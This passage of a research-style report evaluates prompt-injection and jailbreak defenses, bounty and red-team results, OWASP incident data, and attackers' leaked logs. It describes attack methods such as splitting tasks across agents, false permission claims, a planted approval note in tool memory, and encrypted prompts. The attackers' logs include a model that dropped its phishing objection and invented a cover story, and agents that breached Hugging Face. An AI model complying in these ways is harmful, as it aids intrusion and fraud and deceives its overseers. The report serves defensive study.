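| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 50% | 92.5% | 51% |
| | PIPETTE | 5% | 10% | 49% |

In its worst result, 10%, PIPETTE failed on four of the 40 tasks after about 250 tries each. This is a large improvement on 92.5%, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The loss was larger during attacks on Qwen3.6-27B, where the share of user tasks completed fell from 97.5% to about 90%.

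These attacks were fairly weak, though. A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote them, and its instructions contained no information about PIPETTE. Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger attacker would do better against PIPETTE too. All these tests come from He and colleagues, who had not yet released their code, so outsiders have had little chance to attack PIPETTE themselves.

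### Blocking users after repeated flags

Another way to limit attackers is to give them fewer tries. Pfister and colleagues studied this using 279,675 prompts that 15,448 people sent in the Gandalf game in late 2024. They looked at winning sessions in which none of the filters caught the final prompt. Many of these players had triggered a filter several times earlier in the session, so a rule that ended the session after three flagged messages would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

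The attackers were real people with no connection to the defense, but they never faced this rule. The researchers calculated its effect afterwards from recorded sessions. An attacker who knew about the rule might have been more careful, practiced on another chatbot, or opened a new account. The 75% figure is probably too high for determined attackers, though it may be about right for casual ones.

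A limit of three flagged messages per session could work for a recipe website but not for an IT help desk, because the false alarm rate depends heavily on what legitimate users ask. On GPT-4, the combined filters wrongly flagged 1.9% of ordinary prompts but 26.3% of "borderline" ones, which were harmless questions written to resemble attacks, often about passwords and codes. If false alarms are independent, the limit would cut off about 0.6% of ordinary 20-message sessions and about 93% of sessions of the same length made up of borderline questions.

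Some of the other defenses in the game had a drawback that block rates don't measure. Detailed security instructions made GPT-4's answers about 15% shorter, even when it refused no requests. Restricting the chatbot to one job, such as summarizing text, made it harder to attack, since players solved fewer levels on average. This restriction may have little downside for a product that only needs to do that job.

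Blocking by session works better against jailbreaks than against prompt injections. When a job applicant hides instructions in a CV, the flags count against the recruiter who opened it. Ending her session would interrupt her work without stopping the applicant from applying elsewhere. The company would instead have to track and block the source of the document, which is difficult when anyone can submit one.

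### Why some defenses held

A fixed rule works when it covers every way of causing the harm. An agent has a limited number of tools, so a rule can cover every email it tries to send. Deep and colleagues largely conclude that defenses written in code hold and those that rely on models fail, but the input filter that broke first in their experiment included banned patterns written in code. Nobody can list every way to phrase an attack. Deep and colleagues argue that output filters avoid this problem because they have only a few secrets to look for, but those secrets can be encoded in endless ways.

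*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system that keeps the two kinds of protection separate. Each source of text has a fixed trust level, and program code uses only trusted sources to decide what task to perform and which actions to allow. Because there are only a few trust levels, Shkolnikov could check every combination and prove that untrusted text can't authorize an action.

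The system also has a model rewrite untrusted text as plain statements without commands, to keep that text from distorting the answer. No proof is available for this part, so Shkolnikov measured how well it works. It resisted 94% of a fixed set of attacks and 87% of adaptive attacks, and lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 4%.

Even the proof assumes that the operator labels every source correctly and that no attacker has tampered with the code. Defenses with guarantees still need adaptive tests because a capable attacker would target those assumptions, as Narisetty and colleagues did when they attacked the model that writes Progent's rules.

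## Red-team exercises, bounties and government tests of deployed systems

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays outsiders to attack its guardrails and publishes how much effort they needed. Its best-documented guardrail is a set of classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make weapons of mass destruction. In February 2025, participants in a public challenge beat one version within a week. Attackers have since spent about 1,700 hours on a much cheaper successor, which has had one serious failure. Anthropic's results on prompt injection are more mixed. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, resisted nearly all the attacks on a fixed list, but an automated attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded at least once in 31 of 40 coding scenarios.

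### The 2025 bounty

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution. The output classifier rescores the answer with every new token, so it can stop the answer partway through.

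The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single approaches that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the answers needs reliable help with almost all of them. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would have about a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. Sharma and colleagues use a model like this but call it illustrative, since real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

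Anthropic used the bug-bounty company HackerOne to invite 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype defense for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten set questions. Testers knew how the system was built. For most of the program, they could also submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. An answer passed if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards.

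About 183 people actively participated over two months. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required the full detail an unguarded model would give, no report contained more than five answers, and the most successful tester obtained six across all their reports.

Anthropic usually describes this as more than 3,000 hours of testing, the low end of its estimate. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues warn that the estimate may be too high because they calibrated it with testers' self-reported hours.

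The prototype was also far too strict to deploy. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, so some of its success probably came from blocking so much.

The best-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so the classifiers may have done better than the scores suggest. One report seemed to be a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this against the classifier, which is reasonable for judging the classifier itself. But a real attacker could have used the error, and a benchmark run on the classifier alone would not have found it.

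Willison was disappointed that Anthropic asked only for a universal jailbreak, because an attack that works on only some of the questions also shows a worrying gap. A novice may need all ten answers, but a trained chemist who is stuck on one step needs only one. More than 30 reports contained a successful attack on the most vulnerable question, and four contained one on the most resistant, so the bounty is much better evidence of protection against novices than against experts.

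### The public demonstration

Anthropic then built a more practical version, using smaller models and a longer list of permitted topics. In an automated test, 86% of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude alone, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%. No single method of disguising a question got answers to all ten questions in the set.

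People did better than the automated test at getting past the classifiers. From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to do so on eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, with more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

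If the demonstration had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported for a second time that its defense was unbroken. Prize money may also have made a difference. Anthropic first offered prizes on the third day, with $10,000 for passing all eight questions and $20,000 for doing so with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

Anthropic gives two reasons why the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, while someone actually making a weapon would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live service it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and fix the weakness. Both points are fair, but a serious weapons program would have much longer than a week.

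### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic redesigned the system. The old output classifier read the model's answers without the questions, which made some disguised answers hard to recognize. Its replacement, an exchange classifier, reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it.

The final version also has a first check, called a linear probe, that takes very little compute. The probe estimates whether an exchange is harmful from a weighted sum of the numbers the model computes to represent the text as it writes. It sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier overlapped less in what they missed than two ordinary classifiers did.

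Anthropic tested four designs through paid red teaming, with eight target questions. In the table, a serious break is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them:

| System | Attempts by testers | Serious breaks | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Real traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the old system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
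| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe followed by classifier (final) | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The new design saves a lot of computing. It also refused only about 0.05% of requests, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the old system refused only 0.073%, so the new design probably accounts for little of the drop.

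The table is weaker evidence that the final system is harder to break, because serious breaks are rare. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate for two classifiers in sequence, the average would be 1.7, so a single break hardly distinguishes the last two designs. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through the series.

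The results for the two classifiers in sequence depended heavily on who was attacking. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. The footnote doesn't identify the experts or give the hours they spent. Government testers may have been among them, since the paper thanks the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and FAR.AI for attacking various versions. The final system's record of no universal jailbreaks comes from the same kind of bounty, so it doesn't establish that the same experts would fail to break it.

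A successful jailbreak can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks of the kind that had beaten the old classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. A weapon-maker who used either would get many more wrong answers, though the difference between the two suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

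### What measuring effort adds

Attackers found at least one serious break in every design in the table, so hours and attempts are more useful for comparing them. Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks for the old system. The only one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours, and the single serious break in the final system took 30. A casual attacker probably won't spend 30 hours on a jailbreak, but that is less than a week's work for one person in a funded group.

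Anthropic reports that the successful tester of the final system needed 30 hours, while all the testers together, including those who found nothing serious, spent 1,736 hours. An organization that hired testers of average skill might have to pay for about 1,700 hours of work before one of them succeeded, but a very talented or lucky attacker might need only 30.

Payments roughly indicate how much incentive people had to try. The first bounty paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour, and the public demonstration paid about $15 an hour. Some participants surely took part for fun or reputation, but many skilled security consultants could earn more elsewhere, and their absence would make a system look stronger. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that testers might find more powerful attacks with better incentives, since the bounty paid out as soon as an answer reached half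 the detail of one from an unguarded model.

The effort needed to find a jailbreak can also be misleading, because once someone posts a universal jailbreak online, others can copy it in a minute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 accounts for this by rating jailbreaks on four criteria: how much they add to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks they work on, how much work it takes to turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to obtain. Anthropic reserves its "critical" rating for jailbreaks that are severe on all four, and says it has found no evidence of one for Fable 5.1.

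### Prompt injection in the system cards

A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a new model, usually including safety tests. Anthropic's cards now give prompt-injection results by number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

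The rate rose more slowly than it would have if the attempts were independent, probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and others resisted almost everything. With independent attempts, a 17.8% chance each time would give an attacker a 98% chance of success within 20 attempts. On a coding test in the same card, the attack failed in all 200 attempts, so a buyer who saw only that result would have badly misjudged how the model behaves on a desktop.

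The September card for Fable 5.1 includes a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public contests because they worked on many models. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

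The comparison between companies is only approximate. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their protections against injection, but with classifiers that block dangerous topics and can redirect a request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Requests were redirected in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, though attacks succeeded at a similarly low rate with or without redirection. Gray Swan tested the public versions of the other companies' models, with whatever safeguards those include.

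The benchmark is also a static test, and its scores change when Gray Swan adds attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that after fifteen attempts, attackers had succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5. The September card gives rates of 4.8% and 6.5% for the same models. By then Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, which probably account for most of the increase.

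Anthropic warns in the card that fixed lists of attacks can give false security, citing the study by Nasr and colleagues. It therefore also reports results from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan developed. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The table gives its results with and without Anthropic's injection probes, which inspect the material an agent retrieves before the model acts on it. All the models had their extended reasoning switched on:

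| Model | Attempts that succeeded, without probes | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios broken, without probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the fixed list and worse against Shade. A company choosing between them on the static score alone would have picked Fable 5.1, the model that was easier for Shade to attack. The tests differ in more than the attacker, since the benchmark also covers tools and computer use, so these results don't prove that Fable 5.1 is weaker in general.

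For Fable 5.1, the probes cut successful attempts by 78% but the number of scenarios broken by only 42%. The second figure matters more against a persistent attacker.

Shade was not fully adaptive, because Gray Swan trained it on these scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the new ones. Training on the exact scenarios gave it a big advantage, and Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know what system they are facing and risk detection with every attempt. But an attacker trained against the new models and their probes might well have done better.

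A model that resists every attack in one setting can still fail often in another. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, the result behind its headline, but Shade broke 11 of the model's 40 coding scenarios with probes on. For the browser tests in the September card, Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused them on newer ones. If it tested Opus 5 the same way, the browser result is mainly evidence that Opus 5 resists attacks designed for an older model.

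The Decoder contrasts the browser result with OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. That admission goes further than Stuckey's remark in October 2025 that the problem was unsolved. It is consistent with the Shade results, in which even the best model in the table failed in five scenarios with every protection switched on, and with the success of Google DeepMind's swarm of attacking agents against every model it faced.

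### Who attacks, and who decides what counts

Developers choose most of their testers. For the first bounty, Anthropic selected people for their experience, available time and ethical judgment. This is sensible when the questions concern nerve agents, but it leaves out people who would attack for profit or out of malice. The public demonstration was open to anyone, and its participants found a universal jailbreak, which the selected group had not, although they were attacking a less strict system. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced the next program, for Claude Opus 4, which was again by invitation.

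Tests before a release can also be short. For Fable 5.1, the contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to write working exploits for known software flaws. A second contractor, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. By comparison, testers spent 1,736 hours on the final weapons classifiers and found only one serious break, so a short test could easily miss a weakness that rare.

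Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks, which Anthropic then classified. One was work that Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split a task into requests that the policy allows individually. Four of those ten sessions produced a working exploit, each with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic says it expects that such models could do about as well on their own. Running the second model alone on the same tasks would test this. If it did much worse, the sessions would be evidence of a real gap, because an attacker can use both models.

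SecurityWeek describes a similar dispute over a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging an attack on its own product, as it did in the February 2025 demonstration when it decided which of the four winning attacks were universal.

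Anthropic publishes some unfavorable results, including the broken demonstration and the footnote about expert attackers. It also reports that Gray Swan found a mistake in earlier cards, which labeled tests as running without extended reasoning when they had used it. But readers learn about such problems only when the company discloses them.

Published results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic dated the Fable 5.1 card 1 September 2026, and by 11 November Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the next version's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Developers also change classifiers and thresholds between releases, sometimes to fix a weakness or reduce false alarms. Anthropic's own test scores are hard to compare across cards because the attackers change as well. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts on the coding test in February, while newer models failed most of the coding scenarios in September.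 The difference probably reflects a harder test more than weaker models.

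## What incident records and attackers' logs show

In one project, security experts ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications, but it came only twelfth in the public incidents the project collected. The low rank is weak evidence that injections are rare, because most of the project's sources are lists of software flaws, which seldom include injections. It therefore gives a company that has never recorded a successful attack on its AI system little reason to dismiss what researchers can do with 800 attempts per scenario. Elaborate attacks may also be uncommon in practice because attackers often don't need them. In logs that criminals left exposed, many attackers got what they wanted just by saying they had permission.

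### First in the vote, twelfth in the records

Vendors cite the OWASP list to sell their products, but until 2026 it was based entirely on practitioners' judgment. The project's co-chair, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs that for the edition of 4 August 2026 the project collected 7,714 incident records and built classifiers to sort them. The classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to categorize. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells application-security testing, reports that the practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

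Prompt injection kept first place on the list. It would have ranked twelfth on incidents alone, according to RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026). Rock Lambros, whom Cyber Security News names as one of the list's two project leads, appears to have written the post.

The records come from four databases, CVE, GitHub Security Advisories, OSV and AIAAIC. The first three list software flaws, which can get an entry even if nobody has used them in an attack. Only AIAAIC collects cases of harm. Prompt injection's twelfth place is therefore closer to a measure of how often people file reports that fit the category than of how often criminals use the technique.

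RockCyber explains why few people would file a CVE entry for a prompt injection. A CVE entry describes a specific flaw in a specific version of a product. In a prompt injection, the model works as designed but acts on untrusted text, so there is often no faulty version to name, no patch to release, and no vendor who agrees that anything is broken.

OWASP attributes the low count to good defenses: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Invicti goes further and concludes that low counts mean the defenses are working. This may be partly right, since the large developers train their models against injection on behalf of everyone who uses them. But most of the organizations in IANS's survey had no defenses against prompt injection, which doesn't fit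 OWASP's claim that teams fight it hard. The explanation is also difficult to test, because the count would be just as low if attackers weren't trying or if nobody noticed when they succeeded.

Prompt injection's rank also depends on how incidents are categorized. If an injection makes an agent leak customer records, the incident could count as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, or excessive agency, which means giving a model more permissions or freedom than its job requires. Sorting incidents by outcome would rank injection low even if it caused many of them. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes another OWASP review, limited to incidents with AI agents, and reports that prompt injection is a common factor in most of them.

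Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom in their vote, but it came near the top of the incident count. This gap runs the other way but fits the same account, because anyone can check a chatbot's false answer and complain about it in public, while a successful injection usually looks like normal work.

RockCyber also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 for the overall agreement between the experts and the records, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, so the two might agree moderately or not at all. The estimate is imprecise despite the thousands of records, probably because the comparison covers only a dozen or so types of risk. The number of experts is also unclear, since RockCyber puts it at roughly 29 and Invicti writes of hundreds of practitioners.

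### Injections on live websites

Researchers have found prompt injections on live websites, though many are crude. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases. One page had instructions for any AI reading it to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Another had instructions meant to make an agent send $5,000 to the attacker's account, and a personal website had text telling AI screeners that its owner was extremely qualified for a job.

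The most elaborate case was a scam advertisement for "military glasses". Its makers put 24 injections in the page, hidden in different ways, to get an AI ad checker to approve it. Unit 42 believes this is the first reported injection of its kind, but knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker.

Unit 42 says attackers are actively weaponizing prompt injection. Its evidence supports this for attempts, but its researchers could see little of what worked, so their severity ratings reflect what the attacker wanted. A hidden instruction to delete an AI's database is rated critical even if the only program that reads it is a summarizer with no database. The most common goal, at 28.6%, was to make the model produce something irrelevant. Destroying data accounted for 14.2% and getting past content moderation for 9.5%. Unit 42 gives no total, so these percentages can't be converted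 into numbers of cases.

How researchers search also affects what they find. In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint both reported injections on public websites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* says Google drew on a repository of two to three billion crawled pages a month and left out social media. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* says the company searched for stock phrases, such as a command to ignore previous instructions. That method can't find an injection worded like an office notice, as many of Nasr and colleagues' successful ones were. The injections Forcepoint found may look crude because crude ones are the easiest to find.

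In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari (2026) found that models followed injections from real web pages up to 8% of the time. Rates were highest for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and keeping the page's structure reduced them. This was in effect a static test. Even a low success rate can be enough, though, because the same page can target every agent that visits it and the attacker doesn't need most of them to obey.

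### What attackers typed

Attackers' own logs give a closer view, though they mostly concern jailbreaks. On 4 August 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat research group at the networking company Cisco, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which analyzes prompt histories from people who had used AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor for hacking and fraud. The hackers had accidentally exposed the material online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

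Cisco Talos found that most of the time, the user claimed to be allowed to do the task, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Some users said that they owned the target, or that the work was part of a hacking contest or a bug bounty. One saved a note in the tool's permanent memory saying that every target was approved in advance, so they didn't have to argue the point in each session.

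In one case, a user wanted to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the user replied that the recipients were former members of the same site, the model dropped its objection and invented an innocent explanation for file names that suggested they were other companies' customers.

A toolkit called Hephaestus divided each intrusion among more than a dozen agents, each with a narrow task that looked harmless in isolation, so a guardrail that checks one request at a time would have had little to flag. The toolkit's operators broke into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that any model refused a request.

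The models did object or refuse in several other cases, with mixed results. One user, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, was building a tool to flood websites with traffic. The model objected repeatedly, but only after it had written the basic version. Another user, who was probing apps on the messaging service Telegram, got refusals and switched to an "uncensored" model, which did the work without objecting.

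Talos concludes that guardrails did not provide much protection, which is fair for the cases it describes but hard to generalize. Talos doesn't say how many people it studied, so it is unclear how many people "most" refers to. People careless enough to expose their logs may be less skilled than other attackers, and those who gave up after a refusal would have left less evidence.

A professional tester with a client's permission types much the same sentence to a model as a thief does, and Talos judged at least one of its subjects to be a legitimate bug hunter. No classifier can tell the two apart from that sentence alone, so somebody would have to check the claim of permission outside the conversation. This problem is smaller for Anthropic's weapons classifiers, because few people have a legitimate need for detailed answers about nerve agents. The logs are therefore poor evidence about those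 classifiers.

Incident records and attackers' logs weaken the argument that laboratory attacks don't matter because criminals rarely use them. If a plain lie gets past a guardrail, an attacker has no reason to run a search program for hundreds of attempts. In that case, the rarity of elaborate attacks is better evidence that the guardrail was easy to get past than that it would withstand such an attack. As companies close off the easy methods, attackers will have more reason to try the harder ones.

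### Demonstrations and losses

Some attacks would succeed without triggering any alerts in a filter's log. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, August 2026) reports on a technique that encrypts malicious instructions so that they become readable only inside an environment the system trusts. A filter that scans the encrypted text cannot recognize the instructions.

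Demonstrations like this prove that an attack is possible, but not that anyone has lost data to it. Fixing one attack gives little protection against the next unless the fix removes the route altogether, as Microsoft did when it blocked leaks through image links.

The better-documented losses come from people who used a model to attack other people's systems. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* describes logs and stolen files from an intrusion campaign against Mexican government-related bodies. The attackers used Claude extensively, tried to jailbreak it, and collected about 150 gigabytes of sensitive data. Among Cisco Talos's cases, the person who had switched to an uncensored model obtained a database of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records. Another operation stole information from what appear to be 54 targets, using tools written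 with an AI's help.

These victims did not have to be customers of the AI company whose model the attacker used, so an organization that checks only whether its own chatbot has caused an incident would miss this kind of harm.

Surveys give a rough idea of how common AI agent incidents are, but not of what they cost. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* (Cross, 2026) reports on an October 2026 survey of 501 US IT and security professionals by the email-security vendor IRONSCALES. In that survey, most enterprises deploying agents had already had a security incident involving one. In Georgian's spring 2026 survey, only 14% reported a prompt injection or jailbreak in the past year.

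The surveys had different respondents, but much of the gap probably comes from the word "incident", which can cover both an agent deleting the wrong folder by mistake and a serious breach with no human attacker. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards for that test, according to Cisco Talos, so the breach is a warning about what agents can do but is little evidence of whether guardrails resist attackers.

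### How much a clean log can tell a company

A filter's log records only the attacks it caught. If the filter blocks 500 injections one month and 50 the next, attackers may have lost interest or found a wording that the filter misses. The log looks the same in both cases, and a team that never hears about the misses may well grow more confident.

The victims may not notice either. RockCyber points out that most monitoring looks for errors, retries and malformed output, but a model that follows a planted instruction gives a fluent, confident answer. An inflated score, for example, looks like any other score to a recruiter.

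Companies that do notice an injection may not disclose it. They generally have to report serious breaches of personal data, but an injection that only changed a hiring decision would seldom trigger that duty. A new European reporting requirement took effect in September 2026, but Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, says it is not aimed at agents with excessive permissions.

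Some arithmetic shows how quickly poor detection reduces the value of a clean record. Suppose the recruiter's system has processed 10,000 CVs without a known incident. If one CV in a hundred contains hidden instructions, as in the research that Loukides cites, the system has faced about 100 attacks. Let *s* be the chance that an attack succeeds and *d* the chance that the company notices a success. The probability of a clean record is then (1 − *sd*)^100. The table gives the highest value of *s* at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

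| Share of successful attacks the company would notice | Highest success rate still compatible with a clean record |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 5% | 59% |

The company's clean record is good news if it would notice every successful attack, but if it would notice only one in twenty, the attacks could be working more than half the time. It may notice even fewer when the success is an inflated score. The calculation also assumes that the attacks are independent. If most of the applicants had copied the same hidden line from a website, the record would show little more than that the system resists that line.

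A log also describes the system as it used to be. Suppose a recruiter's agent could only score CVs for a year, so the most an attacker could gain was an interview. The company then lets it send email and open the payroll database. The same injection could now gain an attacker far more, which may attract more capable attackers, but the old log doesn't show how the agent will handle them. Many organizations are making this kind of change, and excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 OWASP list. Invicti reports that the vote and the incident data both supported the higher ranking.

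### Where a quiet record helps

A record with no incidents is most informative when many people attack the system, it hasn't changed much, and its failures are easy to see. A shop's public chatbot that can only answer questions is a good example. Hobbyists try to jailbreak such bots for fun and like to post the results. If a year passes with no embarrassing screenshots, the shop can reasonably believe that casual attackers seldom succeed, and it would lose little if one did.

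An internal tool that summarizes a company's own sales reports may instead have a clean record because no outsider's text ever reaches it. That lack of exposure also justifies some confidence, but only until someone uses the tool to summarize an email from a supplier.

The record supports very little confidence in an agent that reads strangers' text, can access private data and can send information out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". A single successful attack could be serious and leave no obvious trace, and an agent that only recently gained these permissions has almost no relevant record. OWASP advises developers to assume that an injection will eventually get through and to restrict what the model can do when that happens. RockCyber also recommends such limits and says they are worth having whether prompt injection really ranks first or twelfth as a risk.

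## Why confidence and test results diverge

A vendor can report that its filter catches 99% of attacks while researchers get past the same filter 90% of the time, and both can be right. Much of the gap exists because they ask different questions, assume different attackers and test different things. People may keep relying on the more favorable number because of sales incentives, the cost of good tests and a lack of feedback from failures, but the evidence for these explanations is weaker.

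All of these explanations could be partly true. They need to explain why people still treat a high score on a static test as a reason to trust a product, rather than why practitioners are complacent in general, since most of those surveyed did not claim to have AI risk under control.

### Counting attacks or looking for one that works

A company that deploys a filter usually wants to know how many attacks it stops, whereas Nasr and colleagues studied whether a determined attacker can get through at all. They write that they were not studying how hard each defense is to break and leave attacks that need fewer resources to future work.

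An invented case shows how different the two answers can be. Suppose a company faces 10,000 casual attacks a year, which cost it $100 each if they succeed, and five targeted attacks, which cost $1 million each. Without a filter, all of them succeed. The company then installs a filter that stops 99% of the casual attacks and 10% of the targeted ones:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
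| Successful casual attacks | 10,000 | 100 |
| Successful targeted attacks | 5 | 4.5 on average |
| Loss from casual attacks | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Loss from targeted attacks | $5,000,000 | $4,500,000 |
| Total expected loss | $6,000,000 | $4,510,000 |

The filter cuts successful attacks by 99% but the expected loss by only a quarter. The detection rate doesn't show this because only five of the 10,005 attacks are targeted. The rate would be 98.95% if the filter missed all five and 99.00% if it caught them all.

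Rando and colleagues draw a similar distinction in assessing the field's progress. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but argue that worst-case security has barely improved, since most models still produced harmful output under attack as of 2025. A developer who cites the average and a researcher who cites the worst case can therefore agree on the facts but disagree about "robustness".

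Narisetty and colleagues think people also drew the wrong conclusion from static scores. In their account, near-zero attack rates measured resistance to a known set of attacks, but readers took them as resistance to attackers in general. CrowdStrike's advertised 99% likewise refers to "prompt attacks", and no text beside it limits the claim to known ones.

A company could learn whether it has been relying on a filter to stop adaptive attacks, or only casual ones, by showing the team behind the filter the result of an adaptive test. A team that expected to stop only casual attacks would not be surprised if the filter failed. If the team responds by removing the agent's access to email, it had probably taken the detection rate as evidence that the filter would stop adaptive attacks too.

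### Which attacker each side pictures

Practitioners doubted academic attack research well before most of them had deployed a language model. At a 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning, several attendees from industry said that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), a group of academics and people from companies such as Meta and Norton, set out to check this claim.

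Researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found no real case that involved adversarial examples. A security company then gave them data from its working detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers closely examined a small group of the others and found decades-old evasion techniques.

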